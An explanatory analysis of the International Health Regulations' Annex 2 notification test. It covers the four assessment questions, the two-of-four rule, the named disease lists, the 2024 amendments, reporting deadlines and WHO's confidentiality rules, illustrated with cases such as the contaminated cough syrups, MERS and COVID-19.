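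**Contaminated cough syrups, from 2022.** In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia began seeing young children with sudden kidney failure. One early suspected cause was *E. coli*, a bacterium that can damage the kidneys. The cause turned out to be syrups containing diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic solvents that can contaminate the ingredients of liquid medicines. WHO received a report about four Indian-made products in September and issued a worldwide alert on 5 October. About 70 children died. India's government disputed the finding, saying its tests of samples from the same products had found no contamination.

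Other countries soon found the same poisons. Indonesia's medicines regulator publicly named contaminated syrups on 20 October, and Uzbekistan reported two more products to WHO on 22 December. By January 2023 WHO had counted more than 300 deaths in the three countries, mostly of children under five. Further alerts followed for products found in the Pacific, Cameroon and Iraq. In October 2025, after more children had died in India, authorities there reported three contaminated syrups to WHO.

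WHO issued these warnings as medical product alerts, which identify a product and its manufacturer so that regulators can remove it from sale. For a known bad batch, an alert is more useful than a notification about a cluster of sick children. But WHO could not issue an alert until someone had linked the illness to a medicine, and the general test can be applied earlier. Several toddlers with unexplained kidney failure would have been enough to begin an assessment, before anyone knew whether an infection or a syrup was the cause.

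### Is the test really built for infections?

Critics say the regulations legally cover all hazards but are designed around infections, and much of the evidence supports this view. Every disease that Annex 2 names is an infection. The 2024 amendments specifically mention respiratory disease, and the new "pandemic emergency" category applies only to communicable diseases. Focal points also have weaker access to chemical and radiological data than to data on infections, and most of the events WHO has recorded are infections.

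*Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a 2023 WHO presentation by Dolea, lists the ten events for which the Director-General had by then convened an Emergency Committee. All were infectious diseases: pandemic influenza, the respiratory disease MERS, polio, three outbreaks of Ebola, Zika, yellow fever, COVID-19 and mpox. Neither Fukushima nor the cough syrups are on the list, though each involved several countries and drew a great deal of international attention.

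This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Emergency Committees are part of the second decision, on whether an emergency exists, so they show little about whether states assess and notify chemical events. Infections would probably dominate the list even if WHO treated all hazards equally, because an epidemic can keep growing by itself, while a poisoning usually stops once people stop taking the product. A chemical event can also qualify without being on a list of named diseases.

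In reply to the broader criticism, WHO says the wide scope was the purpose of the change. Its briefing for governments says that notifiable events "can extend beyond communicable diseases and arise from any origin or source". The stated aim is to detect every event with serious international consequences early enough for states to contain it before it crosses a border. On this view, the wide definition is meant for the unusual events that a narrower one would miss, so it does not matter that most notifications concern infections.

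That is a good defence of the definition, but it does not answer the complaint about the reporting arrangements. A focal point that never hears from the poison centre will not notify WHO of a poisoning, however broadly the law defines disease. The remedy is better links between health officials and the people who monitor food, chemicals and radiation. Narrowing the law to infections would make matters worse, because officials faced with a ward of children with unexplained kidney failure would have to guess the cause before they knew whether they had to assess the event.

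## The four questions and the two-of-four rule

Officials put every event they assess through the same four questions, except for a few diseases that bypass them. Annex 2 sets out the four questions in a one-page flowchart, followed by three pages containing eleven supporting questions. WHO's *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument* (2008) takes its name from the heading of those three pages. As in the early flowchart, a yes to any supporting question is enough for a yes to its main question.

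The examples are "not binding", unlike the two-of-four rule on the last page, so an official may answer yes for a reason they do not cover, or no to an event that resembles one of them. In *Global Public Health Security*, Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007) acknowledged that each question takes some judgment and presented the examples as an aid to it.

### Seriousness

The first question is "Is the public health impact of the event serious?" Officials can answer yes for any of three reasons. One is that the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population. Ten malaria cases in a week may be routine in a lowland district but alarming in a mountain town that has never had any, so officials need earlier counts to compare with the current one.

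Officials can also answer yes if the event has the potential for a high impact, even when few people or none are ill yet. The examples include an agent that spreads easily or kills many of its victims, a drug or vaccine that has stopped working, infections among health staff, and toxic material that could contaminate a large area. Some examples concern the setting, such as a crowded city, undernourished people among those at risk, or a war or flood that would slow the response. Officials base their answer on laboratory results and what they know about the patients and the place.

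The third way is that the country needs outside help to investigate or control the event, for example because it lacks laboratory staff, drugs or protective equipment. This depends more on the country than on the disease, so an outbreak that is manageable in a state with twenty laboratories can be serious in a state with one overworked laboratory. Counting this makes sense in a rule about international danger, because an outbreak that a state cannot contain is more likely to reach its neighbours. But a government may have to admit a weakness to answer honestly.

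A moderate rise in dengue, a mosquito-borne fever, is a borderline case. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) included one among ten invented events they sent to focal points for *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization*. They concluded that officials would fully agree on whether such a rise is serious only if someone defined numerical thresholds. By contrast, nobody disputed that drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic is serious.

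### Unusual or unexpected events

The question "Is the event unusual or unexpected?" has two supporting questions, one for "unusual" and one for "unexpected". An event is unusual if its cause, source or route of transmission is unknown, if patients are sicker than expected or have strange symptoms, or if it would not normally occur in that area, season or population. It is unexpected if the country had eliminated the disease or had never reported it before. The evidence comes from negative laboratory tests, doctors' descriptions and the country's disease records.

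WHO's *Proposed draft decision instrument for assessment of public health emergencies* listed suspected releases among the examples here. The adopted version omits them, perhaps because of the dispute over deliberate releases. A deliberate release would usually qualify anyway, because its source or location would be unusual.

The hardest cases are developments that experts have predicted in general but that are still rare in practice. For a survey in 2009, Haustein and colleagues invented a local outbreak of a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (a common hospital bacterium) that no antibiotic could treat. Doctors had warned about growing resistance for years, so in one sense the outbreak was expected, but such a strain was very unusual at the time. Most respondents thought the outbreak was serious, so whether to notify WHO depended largely on how they interpreted this question.

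### International spread

For the third question, "Is there a significant risk of international spread?", officials first look for a link with similar events in other states. They then look for a person, animal, contaminated product or anything else that could carry the agent across a border. If the disease is already spreading locally, one example is a patient who has travelled abroad within the past month, attended an international gathering such as a pilgrimage, or had close contact with a traveller. Two other examples are pollution that could cross a border and an event in a busy transit area with weak sanitary controls. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interviews with patients and knowledge of local traffic, rivers and winds.

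These examples describe the circumstances of an event. The early draft also listed a pathogen with high epidemic potential as a sign of spread, but the adopted annex lists it as a sign of seriousness. Haustein and colleagues noticed the effect of this change in a scenario where pneumonia resembling SARS kills several health workers. Anyone who remembers SARS would expect such a disease to spread across borders, but an official who relies on the printed examples might answer no until a patient turns out to have been abroad, because the examples suggest that only an imminent risk is significant. The annex does not define "significant", and the researchers suggested that WHO consider a clearer definition.

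### Travel and trade restrictions

The last question is "Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?" Officials answer yes if similar events have led to restrictions before, or if the suspected source is food, water or other goods that the country has exported or imported. They also answer yes if the event is connected with an international gathering or an area of heavy international tourism, or if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. A health ministry will not have all of this information itself and may need to ask the customs service or the trade ministry.

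One practice case in the scenario worksheet of about 2003 is borderline. Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from animal urine, is endemic in the country. Animals in a park near the capital have it, and in the past month there have been one confirmed human case, who died, and two suspected cases nearby. Foreign tourists visit the park. The tourism example suggests answering yes to the question about travel restrictions, but it is hard to imagine many governments imposing them because of one park. If officials judge the event serious because of the death, but not unusual or likely to spread, the duty to notify depends on whether they follow the example or try to predict what other governments would do.

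### Eleven combinations out of sixteen

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways. The two-of-four rule requires notification for 11 of them.

| Number of yes answers | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Not notified at this stage |
| One | 4 | Not notified at this stage |
| Two | 6 | Notify WHO |
| Three | 4 | Notify WHO |
| Four | 1 | Notify WHO |

The flowchart that WHO prints matches this count. It has exactly the six boxes needed to take the questions in order and stop once the result is certain. Seriousness needs one box. Unusualness needs two, one for officials with one yes so far and one for those with none. Spread needs the same two, because officials with two yeses have already stopped. Restrictions needs only one, for officials with exactly one yes, because those with three noes can no longer reach two yeses.

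An official reaches the second box on spread only after answering no on both seriousness and unusualness. The box is needed because an event that is neither serious nor unusual must still be notified if it is likely to spread and to provoke restrictions. A batch of exported cheese with a common, mild strain of salmonella might fit. If the chart stopped after those two noes, it would require notification for ten combinations of answers instead of eleven, and would contradict the written rule that any two yeses are enough.

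WHO had considered a looser rule in an April 2002 working paper, *Core Requirements in Public Health Surveillance and Response*. A state would have had to notify an event that was serious and also either unusual or unexpected. A significant risk of either spread or restrictions would have been enough alone. The table compares this rule with other possible ones. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that each answer is yes for one event in five and that the answers are independent.

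| Rule | Combinations that require notification, out of 16 | Share of events notified in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | 15 | 59% |
| April 2002 working paper | 13 | 39% |
| At least two yeses | 11 | 18% |
| At least three yeses | 5 | 3% |
| Four yeses | 1 | 0.2% |

In practice, the answers to the four questions are not independent, because a serious outbreak of an unusual disease is also more likely to spread and to frighten trading partners. The real percentages would therefore differ, but the order of the rules would stay the same.

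With a one-of-four rule, WHO would hear about many events that endanger nobody abroad. In another scenario used by Haustein and colleagues, an accident caused blast and burn injuries, which respondents agreed would neither spread nor lead to restrictions. If there were enough victims for the event to count as serious, a one-of-four rule would still require a report. A rule that required four yeses would leave too many events unreported. In the first week of the dockworkers' fever, nobody could show that other countries were likely to close their ports to the town's ships, so the state would not have to notify WHO of an unexplained and possibly contagious disease. Any government could also avoid notifying WHO by defending a no to just one question.

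No single question is necessary or sufficient under the two-of-four rule. An event can fail any one question and still qualify on two others, but one yes alone is not enough. Each question has a yes in seven of the eleven notifiable combinations of answers. The rule also tolerates some mistakes. If an event deserves three yeses and an official misses one, the state still has to notify WHO, and one mistaken yes about an otherwise harmless event does not trigger a report. But if an event deserves exactly two yeses, missing either one means the rule no longer requires notification.

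The supporting questions make the threshold lower than it looks. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible patterns of answers. Only 29 of these have no yeses or have them all under one main question, so the other 2,019 lead to notification. For most real events, the answer to most of the questions is no, so the count doesn't show how often states have to report. But an official who wants to report can usually find two grounds easily.

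A single fact can also be enough for both yes answers. In the early draft, exported food and international tourism each appeared under both the spread question and the restrictions question, so an ordinary outbreak at a beach resort could have qualified on its location alone. The adopted annex lists both only under restrictions, and the tourism must be "intense". International gatherings still appear under both questions.

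One proposal in the negotiations over the 2024 amendments would have replaced the criteria and added a scoring system. Scores could give more weight to a deadly disease than to a few calls from journalists, whereas the present rule counts both equally. In 2023 an expert committee advising WHO found some of the proposed criteria useful but warned that others might delay notification. The states kept the four questions and the two-of-four rule unchanged.

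### A pneumonia cluster over nine days

A hypothetical outbreak at a provincial hospital shows how the answers to the four questions can change. The outbreak happens in winter, and the hospital does not record why its staff are off sick.

| Day | Staff ill (deaths) | New information | Serious | Unusual | Spread | Restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (0) | Rapid tests indicate seasonal influenza | Yes | No | No | No | Not notified at this stage |
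| 2 | 4 (0) | A better test finds no influenza; other results are pending | Yes | No | No | No | Not notified at this stage |
| 4 | 7 (1) | Tests for all the usual causes are negative | Yes | Yes | No | No | Notify WHO |
| 6 | 11 (2) | A sick doctor had just attended a conference abroad; a foreign embassy asks for details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send WHO an update |
| 9 | 12 (2) | The laboratory finds *Legionella* in the patients and the staff showers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Send WHO an update |

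On the first day, two nurses from the same ward have pneumonia. Officials answer yes to the question about serious public health impact because Annex 2 lists infections among health staff as an example. They answer no to the other three questions because influenza in winter is neither unusual nor unexpected, neither nurse has travelled, and nobody abroad has heard about the cases. With only one yes, they reach the box marked "Not notified at this stage. Reassess when more information becomes available."

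That instruction means the officials have to keep gathering information and repeat the questions when something changes. The flowchart sets no interval for this and assigns it to no one, so a careful office will note which facts could change its answers and who will supply them. Here, those facts are the result of the confirmatory test, any new patient among the staff, and the nurses' recent contacts. If nobody follows them up, the office can decide correctly on the first day and still have missed a required notification by the end of the week.

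The second day is harder because four people are ill and the influenza result was wrong, so one could already argue that the cause is unknown. The officials decide not to call it unknown while routine tests are still running. The flowchart has no box for "don't know", but they can consult WHO in confidence instead of choosing an answer. Another official could reasonably have answered yes and notified WHO that day.

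On day four the cluster clearly becomes notifiable, because tests have ruled out the usual causes and officials can now answer yes to a second question. The state must notify WHO within 24 hours of this assessment, even though no one has shown that the disease passes between people and the answers to the questions about international spread and travel or trade restrictions are still no.

By day six all four answers are yes. The state does not need to notify WHO again, but must pass on the new facts. On day nine the laboratory identifies a strain of *Legionella* that the standard urine test misses. People catch these bacteria by inhaling water droplets, and almost never from one another, so the doctor's trip no longer matters and the embassy has little reason for concern. The answers on spread and restrictions change back to no. The other two remain yes, because twelve infected staff is still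 an unusual number for one hospital.

### Unusual compared with what?

On day two the officials had four cases and nothing to compare them with. Suppose the hospital had kept records and staff caught pneumonia independently of one another, at an average of *m* cases a month. The chance of four or more cases in a month would then be

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

If the hospital averages one case a month, this probability is about 2%, so officials could have called the cluster unusual and notified WHO two days earlier. If it averages three, which might be normal in a bad winter, the probability is about 35%, and four cases are only weak evidence of anything unusual. Without records, nobody can tell which average applies.

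Surveillance under the regulations relies on such comparisons. The 2002 WHO working paper defined an unusual or unexpected event as illness or death above the level expected for the time and place. Annex 1, as reprinted by the European Commission, still requires every state to be able to detect disease "above expected levels" in all parts of its territory. A country with few laboratories and poor records often cannot know what level to expect. The missing baseline may also weaken its answer to a second of the four questions, whether the event is serious, because that can depend on whether the number of cases is large for the place and time.

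A poor baseline can produce false alarms as well as missed events. When a country buys its first machine for identifying viruses, its laboratory will probably find several it has never reported. Under the examples, each could count as unexpected even if it has infected people there for decades. Baselines also change over time. If hospitals find untreatable bacteria every month, officials may start to treat them as normal, although the danger to patients has not fallen.

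The question can be defended because the adopted annex does not limit it to numbers above a baseline. A doctor can recognise strange symptoms or an unexplained cause without statistics, and the hospital cluster qualified on day four for that reason. Haustein and colleagues regard the broad scope of the regulations as a major strength because it leaves room for threats nobody can foresee. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) would tighten the criteria for serious and unusual events if states began sending many more notifications. But they too want to leave enough room for interpretation to cover unknown threats.

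This defence is convincing for new diseases. It is weaker for a familiar disease that slowly becomes more common, because often only case counts will reveal the change. An office without case counts needs better surveillance rather than a stricter definition, since it could not apply a numerical threshold either.

### Predicting how other countries will react

To answer the fourth question, officials must predict political decisions in other countries. Haustein and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why respondents differed on cases such as wheat contaminated with ochratoxin A, a mould toxin. Importing countries may ban a cargo because of a real danger, pressure from their own farmers or a newspaper story, and epidemiologists have no special skill in predicting which it will be.

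Whether a country must notify WHO also depends on its economy. Suppose two countries have the same outbreak, which is serious but familiar and unlikely to spread. One exports seafood that might be the source to many countries, while the other exports nothing. Only the first must notify WHO, because the risk of trade restrictions gives it a second yes. Foot-and-mouth disease affects livestock and very rarely infects people, so an outbreak can easily provoke trade bans while posing almost no danger to human health. Even the expert panel in the survey disagreed about whether it was notifiable.

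The test's most uncomfortable feature is that a government's fear of restrictions can become a reason to report. If a minister argues that a report would ruin the tourist season, that gives officials a reason to answer yes to the question about travel or trade restrictions. The report may then help cause the restrictions that made it necessary.

There is still a good case for the question. The regulations aim partly to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, so an event likely to cause such interference concerns WHO even if the danger to health is modest. If WHO has reliable information early, it can counter rumours and tell other governments when a ban is unjustified. The supporting questions also make restrictions easier to predict, because officials can check whether similar events led to them, whether a suspect product was exported, and whether foreign officials have called.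 If foreign officials have already called, staying silent is unlikely to protect the country from restrictions for long.

A yes to the question is also not enough by itself to require notification. It decides the result in only three of the eleven combinations of answers that require notification, those with exactly one other yes.

This defence is weak where it assumes that other states will listen to WHO. The committee that advised WHO in 2023 noted that countries which reported Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, faced border restrictions that went against WHO's recommendations. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* summarises research which found that the main barriers to notification are probably within countries, including political concern about such restrictions, rather than faults in the annex. The fourth question gives WHO earlier warning of a possible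 overreaction, but the reporting country still suffers if other governments ignore WHO's advice.

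## The diseases that are still named

Annex 2 contains two short lists of diseases, which member states restored during the negotiations of 2004 and 2005. A state must notify WHO of every case of a disease on the first list below. It must always use the four questions to assess events involving a disease on the second list.

| Always notified | Always assessed |
|---|---|
| Smallpox | Cholera |
| Polio caused by wild-type virus | Pneumonic plague |
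| Human influenza caused by a new subtype | Yellow fever |
| SARS | Viral haemorrhagic fevers (Ebola, Lassa, Marburg) |
| | West Nile fever |
| | Other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease |

The annex, which the European Commission reprinted with the 2024 amendments, gives a reason for each list. Every case of an always-notified disease counts as unusual and potentially serious, much as the 2005 expert group had proposed, so an official only has to establish the diagnosis.

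Diseases are on the always-assessed list because they have already done serious harm and spread quickly between countries. An official still has to assess the current event, even though this history also sounds like two yes answers. If the history were enough to require notification, every case of cholera would be notifiable again, as it was before 2005.

Diseases on the always-assessed list go through the same four questions as other events, but listing them removes one preliminary judgement. Someone has to recognise that an event involving an unlisted disease might be of international concern before it is assessed, while yellow fever must be assessed even if the cases look routine. The last entry on the list, diseases of special national or regional concern, is much weaker in this respect. Annex 2 does not specify who decides which diseases these are, so a government can probably leave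 out one that it would prefer not to assess.

### What counts as a case

A footnote to both lists refers officials to WHO's case definitions. The World Health Assembly resolution that amended the regulations, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), kept this footnote. In outline, WHO defines a notifiable case of each of the four always-notified diseases as follows.

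| Disease | What makes a case notifiable |
|---|---|
| Smallpox | Fever and exhaustion two to four days before a typical rash, with the spots on any one part of the body all at the same stage, no other explanation, and laboratory confirmation |
| Wild-type polio | Sudden limp paralysis in a child under 15, or a paralysing illness at any age that doctors suspect is polio, with wild poliovirus in the stool of the patient or a close contact |
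| New influenza | A recent, laboratory-confirmed human infection with an influenza A virus whose main surface protein is not a variant of those already circulating widely in people; the person need not be ill |
| SARS | Laboratory-confirmed infection with the SARS coronavirus in a person who has fever, breathing symptoms and lung damage with no other explanation, or who has worked in a laboratory that handles or stores the virus |

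These details can decide whether a state has to report. Suppose a woman and a man have both helped to cull chickens infected with H5N1 bird flu. The woman feels well, but a laboratory confirms from a nasal swab that she is infected. The man had a fever some months ago, and a single blood sample now shows antibodies to the virus. The state must notify WHO of the woman's case, because her infection is recent and the definition does not require illness. It has no automatic duty to report the man's, since one antibody result usually can't show when he was infected. Officials can still assess his case using the four questions.

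If WHO's definition required symptoms, neither worker would count as a case. Other countries might then not learn that the virus could infect people until it had made someone ill.

The footnote also gives WHO considerable influence over the lists. Member states can add or remove a disease only by amending the regulations, which takes years, but WHO can revise a definition without a vote of the Assembly. WHO could not reasonably use a definition to add an entirely different disease, however, and that limit became important after 2005.

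### How the names have aged

Smallpox and SARS, two of the four diseases that countries must always report, have had no known cases for a long time. The last known smallpox cases were in Birmingham, England, in 1978, in an outbreak linked to a laboratory, and the last reported SARS cases were in 2004. In practice, the list now applies mainly to wild polio and new influenza viruses.

The influenza entry has remained the most useful because it covers a class of viruses, including ones not yet discovered. In March 2013 Chinese laboratories found a bird flu virus called H7N9 in three patients, the first known human infections with it. China notified WHO on 31 March, within days of the confirmation. Because the entry already covered H7N9, nobody had to amend Annex 2 first or argue about whether three cases were enough.

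SARS is a disease caused by one particular coronavirus. In 2012 scientists identified a related virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe pneumonia that has killed about a third of known patients. MERS did not meet the definition of SARS and was not named on the always-assessed list. The four questions easily covered it because the first known patients were gravely ill and the virus was new. A virologist in Jeddah announced the discovery on an internet mailing list on 20 September 2012, and two days later Britain told WHO about a Qatari patient in a London hospital.

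Tests on stored samples then showed that MERS had also caused an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia at a hospital in Jordan that April. Several of the patients were health workers. An official could have answered yes to the questions about whether the event was serious and unusual months before anyone had heard of the virus.

COVID-19 followed much the same path through the annex. On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia without a known cause, seven of them severe. That was enough for the same two yes answers. In February 2020 virologists named the new virus SARS-CoV-2 because it is closely related to the virus of 2003. COVID-19 still did not count as SARS, which is on the always-notified list, because WHO's definition of a SARS case requires infection with the earlier virus. If it had counted, countries would have had to notify every case separately,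 which would have become unworkable within weeks.

The list covers only polio caused by wild-type virus, which leaves out most recent cases of paralysis from polio. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where too few people are immune and, after circulating for long enough, regain the ability to paralyse. From 2017 to 2024, these vaccine-derived viruses paralysed more people each year than wild ones did. WHO's guidance on the case definitions advises states that they should generally notify a vaccine-derived virus under the general test, even one found in sewage when there are no patients, because the finding is unexpected and potentially serious. The duty to notify these viruses therefore rests on an assessment rather than on the list.

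The four questions worked less consistently for mpox, a relative of smallpox that is usually milder. Neither list includes it by name, although a country could treat it as a disease of special regional concern. In May 2022 Britain reported a case in a traveller from Nigeria and soon afterwards found patients who had not travelled to Africa. This was clearly unusual in Europe, and the patients' contacts made further spread likely.

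In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where doctors had seen mpox for decades, it was much harder to say whether the cases were unusual. The country recorded more than 14,000 suspected cases in 2023, but the number had been rising for many years, so each new total was less surprising. Officials there could still answer yes on seriousness and, as the disease reached new areas, on international spread. The test could identify mpox as notifiable in both places, but the result was much clearer where the disease was rare than where it was killing the most people.

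### The changes proposed after COVID-19

In 2022 member states proposed amendments throughout the regulations, including two sets of changes to Annex 2. A Review Committee of experts assessed them, and WHO (2023) printed the committee's advice beside the proposed wording.

| Proposal | The committee's view | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Always notify clusters of severe acute pneumonia of unknown cause | A useful addition after COVID-19 | States adopted similar wording, but only require an assessment |
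| Always notify clusters of other severe infections if spread between people cannot be ruled out | Too broad, and likely to prejudge the assessment | Dropped |
| Replace the four questions with a points score | Some useful criteria, but a less sensitive test overall | Dropped |

The first two proposals would have added clinical descriptions, such as unexplained pneumonia, to the always-notified list of named diseases such as SARS. A state would then have had to report a cluster like the one in Wuhan without going through the four questions.

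The committee's objection to the second proposal is easy to understand, because nobody can rule out spread between people on the first day of almost any outbreak of severe infection. Three patients with meningitis in a student residence would qualify, and so might a group with severe food poisoning. The state would have to notify WHO before its officials had done the work that the rest of the annex requires.

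The scoring proposal was a much larger change. It contained 17 yes-or-no questions under four headings: geographical spread, the characteristics of the event, its effect on health care, and its social and economic effects. Each yes earned one point. A score of 5 or less meant the state should keep monitoring the event internally, a score of 5 to 11 meant it should notify WHO, and a score above 11 also marked a potential international emergency. An event that scored exactly 5 therefore fell into both of the first two ranges, which had opposite instructions.

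The proposed score gave a risk of international spread one point, the same as an effect on local tourism. The committee pointed out that an event could be unexpected, serious, different from the disease's usual pattern and likely to spread abroad, and still earn only four points. The government would then not report it to WHO. Under the present rule, the same event gets three yes answers, and two are enough to require notification.

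Some questions also put new diseases at a disadvantage. One asked whether more than one country had already notified the event, and another whether an eradicated disease had returned. The first country to find a new virus would have had to answer no to both. The dockworkers' fever would have scored about three points in its first week, for being serious, unexpected and able to spread, so WHO would not have heard about it until the outbreak got worse.

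The committee thought some of the proposed questions might be useful, including whether more than one part of the national health system had flagged an event and whether treatment or hospital admissions had risen sharply. It was more doubtful about questions on fear, stigma, social interaction and the local economy, because officials often can't know such effects when they first have to notify WHO. According to WHO, the committee also found the proposal harder to judge because it came without a specific rationale, although it would have replaced criteria that had been extensively piloted before 2007.

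WHO's agenda for a negotiating session in December 2023 grouped Annex 2 with the articles on declaring an emergency. What happened to the annex may therefore have depended partly on the larger debate over those articles, in which some states wanted an official alert level below an emergency.

### What the 2024 text changed

In the end the states changed only the middle box of the flowchart, adding clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". The lists of diseases that are always notified and those that are always assessed stayed the same, so MERS, COVID-19, vaccine-derived polio and mpox are still not named on either.

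The word "novel", which was not in the proposal, means the assessment also covers clusters that a laboratory has traced to a new virus. Such a cluster is no longer unexplained, but its cause is still novel, so officials must include it.

The states also replaced "including" with "and" before "those of unknown causes or sources". In the older wording, events without a known cause were one kind of event of potential international concern. Read literally, the new wording makes them a separate category, so officials would have to assess an unexplained event even if they saw nothing international about it. The negotiators probably did not intend to send every unexplained illness through Annex 2, and the sentence is now too clumsy to support much argument from its grammar.

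Moving unexplained pneumonia from the always-notified list to the middle box had a larger effect. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia will usually get two yes answers, because several people are severely ill and nobody knows why. But officials have to give those answers, and a government that wants to wait can dispute one of them. The Wuhan announcement of 31 December reported no deaths and no clear evidence of spread between people. A cautious or frightened official could have cited both points to argue that the impact was not yet serious. Under the original proposal, the cluster would have had to be notified anyway.

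There was still a reasonable case for the softer version. Hospitals often fail to find the cause of a pneumonia, especially where laboratories are poor, and several such patients in one winter week are not unusual in a large city. An automatic duty to report could have produced many reports from countries with weak laboratories and few from countries that could quickly identify an ordinary cause.

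### Is the fixed list worth keeping?

The best argument for a short fixed list is that it leaves little to decide. Once a laboratory confirms wild polio, the country must notify WHO. No further assessment is needed, which saves time and gives a reluctant minister less to dispute.

Notification is this fast only after the diagnosis, though. The first three H7N9 patients fell ill in February and early March 2013, weeks before the laboratory result that made their cases notifiable.

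Critics also worry that fixed lists narrow attention. Surveillance staff learn the named diseases, laboratories buy tests for them, and an official who finds nothing on the list may assume that there is nothing to report. That assumption is legally wrong, but people under pressure do not always read as far as the middle box, which covers unlisted events. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because an event that nobody assessed leaves little trace. The Review Committee supported mentioning unexplained pneumonia even though the general wording already covered such cases, which suggests that its members did not want to rely on that wording alone.

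The always-notified list was no help with MERS or COVID-19, and the test beside it was indispensable, but neither disease shows that the list did harm. Dropping smallpox or polio from it would not have helped anyone recognise a new coronavirus sooner, and would have let governments argue over the few cases that need no discussion. The list seems worth keeping for events that are rare, recognisable and alarming even as a single case, preferably with entries as broad as the one for influenza. A similar entry for coronaviruses new to humans would have covered both MERS and COVID-19 once a laboratory had identified the virus, but it would not have helped the hospital in Jordan in April 2012, when the MERS virus had not yet been identified.

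## Deadlines, uncertainty and confidential consultation

The regulations require national officials to be able to assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event meets the Annex 2 test, the National Focal Point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A state therefore has at most three days to notify WHO after a report reaches the national level.

The second limit is firmer because Article 6 applies it to every notifiable event. The 48-hour limit appears only in Annex 1, in the list of core capacities that the European Commission reprinted. On a strict reading, that list requires a state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but not to do so every time. Hospitals and regional offices must pass information on "immediately", with no limit in hours. Neither time limit has started while the port hospital is still treating its six dockworkers as unrelated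 patients.

### An assessment that never ends

Suppose the hospital's report on the dockworkers reaches the health ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday 2 March. Officials have until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to assess it. If they answer yes to two questions, the focal point has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 5 March to notify WHO.

But suppose the officials decide on Wednesday that they cannot judge the event until a foreign laboratory has tested the patients' blood. The results arrive on 16 March and rule out one virus, so the ministry sends more samples and waits until 30 March. Four weeks after the first report, the assessment is still open, so the 24 hours have not begun and the ministry can claim that it has not missed the deadline in Article 6.

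Annex 2 gives little support for waiting like this, because an unknown cause already counts as unusual, and officials who answer "no" for lack of evidence can reassess later.

Something similar may have happened in Guinea in 2014. On 10 March local health services told the health ministry about clusters of a deadly, unexplained illness with fever, vomiting and severe diarrhoea. The deaths and the unknown cause were enough for two yes answers, so a notification was due by about 13 March. On 23 March, shortly after a French laboratory identified the virus, WHO announced that Guinea had notified it of an Ebola outbreak. WHO's African office had heard about the illness in the meantime. It is unclear when officials in the capital considered their assessment complete.

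### What a state has to tell WHO

On the first day, Article 6 requires a state to report only the event and any health measures it has taken. In the dockworkers' case, the state could report that six men have fever and kidney failure, that the usual tests are negative, and that the hospital has isolated the men.

The state must then keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. Where possible, this includes test results, the numbers of cases and deaths, the source and type of the risk, and the case definition, which is the rule for who counts as a patient. WHO needs the definition to interpret the numbers. If the ministry first counts only dockworkers and later counts anyone in the town with the same symptoms, the total may double in a day even though the disease hasn't spread. When necessary, the state must also report any difficulties it faces and help it needs.

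The article covers only information that the state has, so a country without a suitable laboratory can leave out test results without breaking the rule. Under Annex 1, local health workers should send almost the same details to the next level. If that reporting works, the focal point can largely pass on what the hospital has already recorded.

### Consulting WHO before the answers are clear

Article 8 covers events that a state does not have to notify, especially those about which officials know too little to complete the Annex 2 test. The state can keep WHO informed through its focal point, ask which health measures are appropriate, and request help assessing the evidence. On that Wednesday, the ministry could have told WHO about its six unexplained cases, asked how to protect hospital staff, and requested help interpreting the test results.

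A state can also consult WHO about an event that clearly falls below the threshold. The experts who reviewed the proposed amendments knew of cases in which a state answered yes to only one of the four questions and considered consulting WHO under Article 8. WHO would then know about an event that might become notifiable the next day. Once two answers are yes, however, the state must notify WHO and cannot just consult it.

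States rarely use Article 8. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023) describes it as "seldom explicitly applied" and does not explain why. One likely reason is that the same confidentiality rules protect notifications and consultations, so a government gains no extra secrecy by consulting rather than notifying. Another is that an official can telephone a contact at WHO without mentioning Article 8, and the report's wording does not rule out many such calls.

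Article 8 was a response to a problem that WHO had tried to solve in 2002 with a "provisional notification". Early in an outbreak, a state would have contacted WHO in confidence, and the two would have assessed the danger together. They might then have issued a joint statement, for example that the threat was purely national, or that the disease might spread but only certain control measures were needed. The provisional stage would have ended when the risk of international spread increased or evidence of such spread appeared. WHO would then have consulted the state and released the information other countries needed to protect themselves.

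WHO also offered to lend its credibility, once the news came out, to any state that had worked with it from the start. A state that had kept quiet would face other countries' restrictions without that support.

The adopted regulations made ordinary notifications confidential, which removed much of the need for provisional ones, and moved early consultation with WHO to Article 8. This article is broader than the 2002 proposal because it includes events that officials already know to be below the threshold. But it does not provide for a joint statement, and an increased risk of spread is no longer enough for WHO to release the information. As a result, the affected state's information stays confidential for longer and its neighbours may be warned later.

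### When WHO may share the information

Under Article 11, WHO may use what a state tells it to verify and assess the event and to offer help. Unless the state agrees, WHO may not make the information generally available to other countries until one of these conditions applies:

- The Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination has spread internationally.
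- Control measures are unlikely to stop international spread because of the nature of the agent, or of the animals, insects or other sources that carry it.
- The state lacks the capacity to prevent further spread.
- The movement of travellers or goods that may be affected calls for international control measures immediately.

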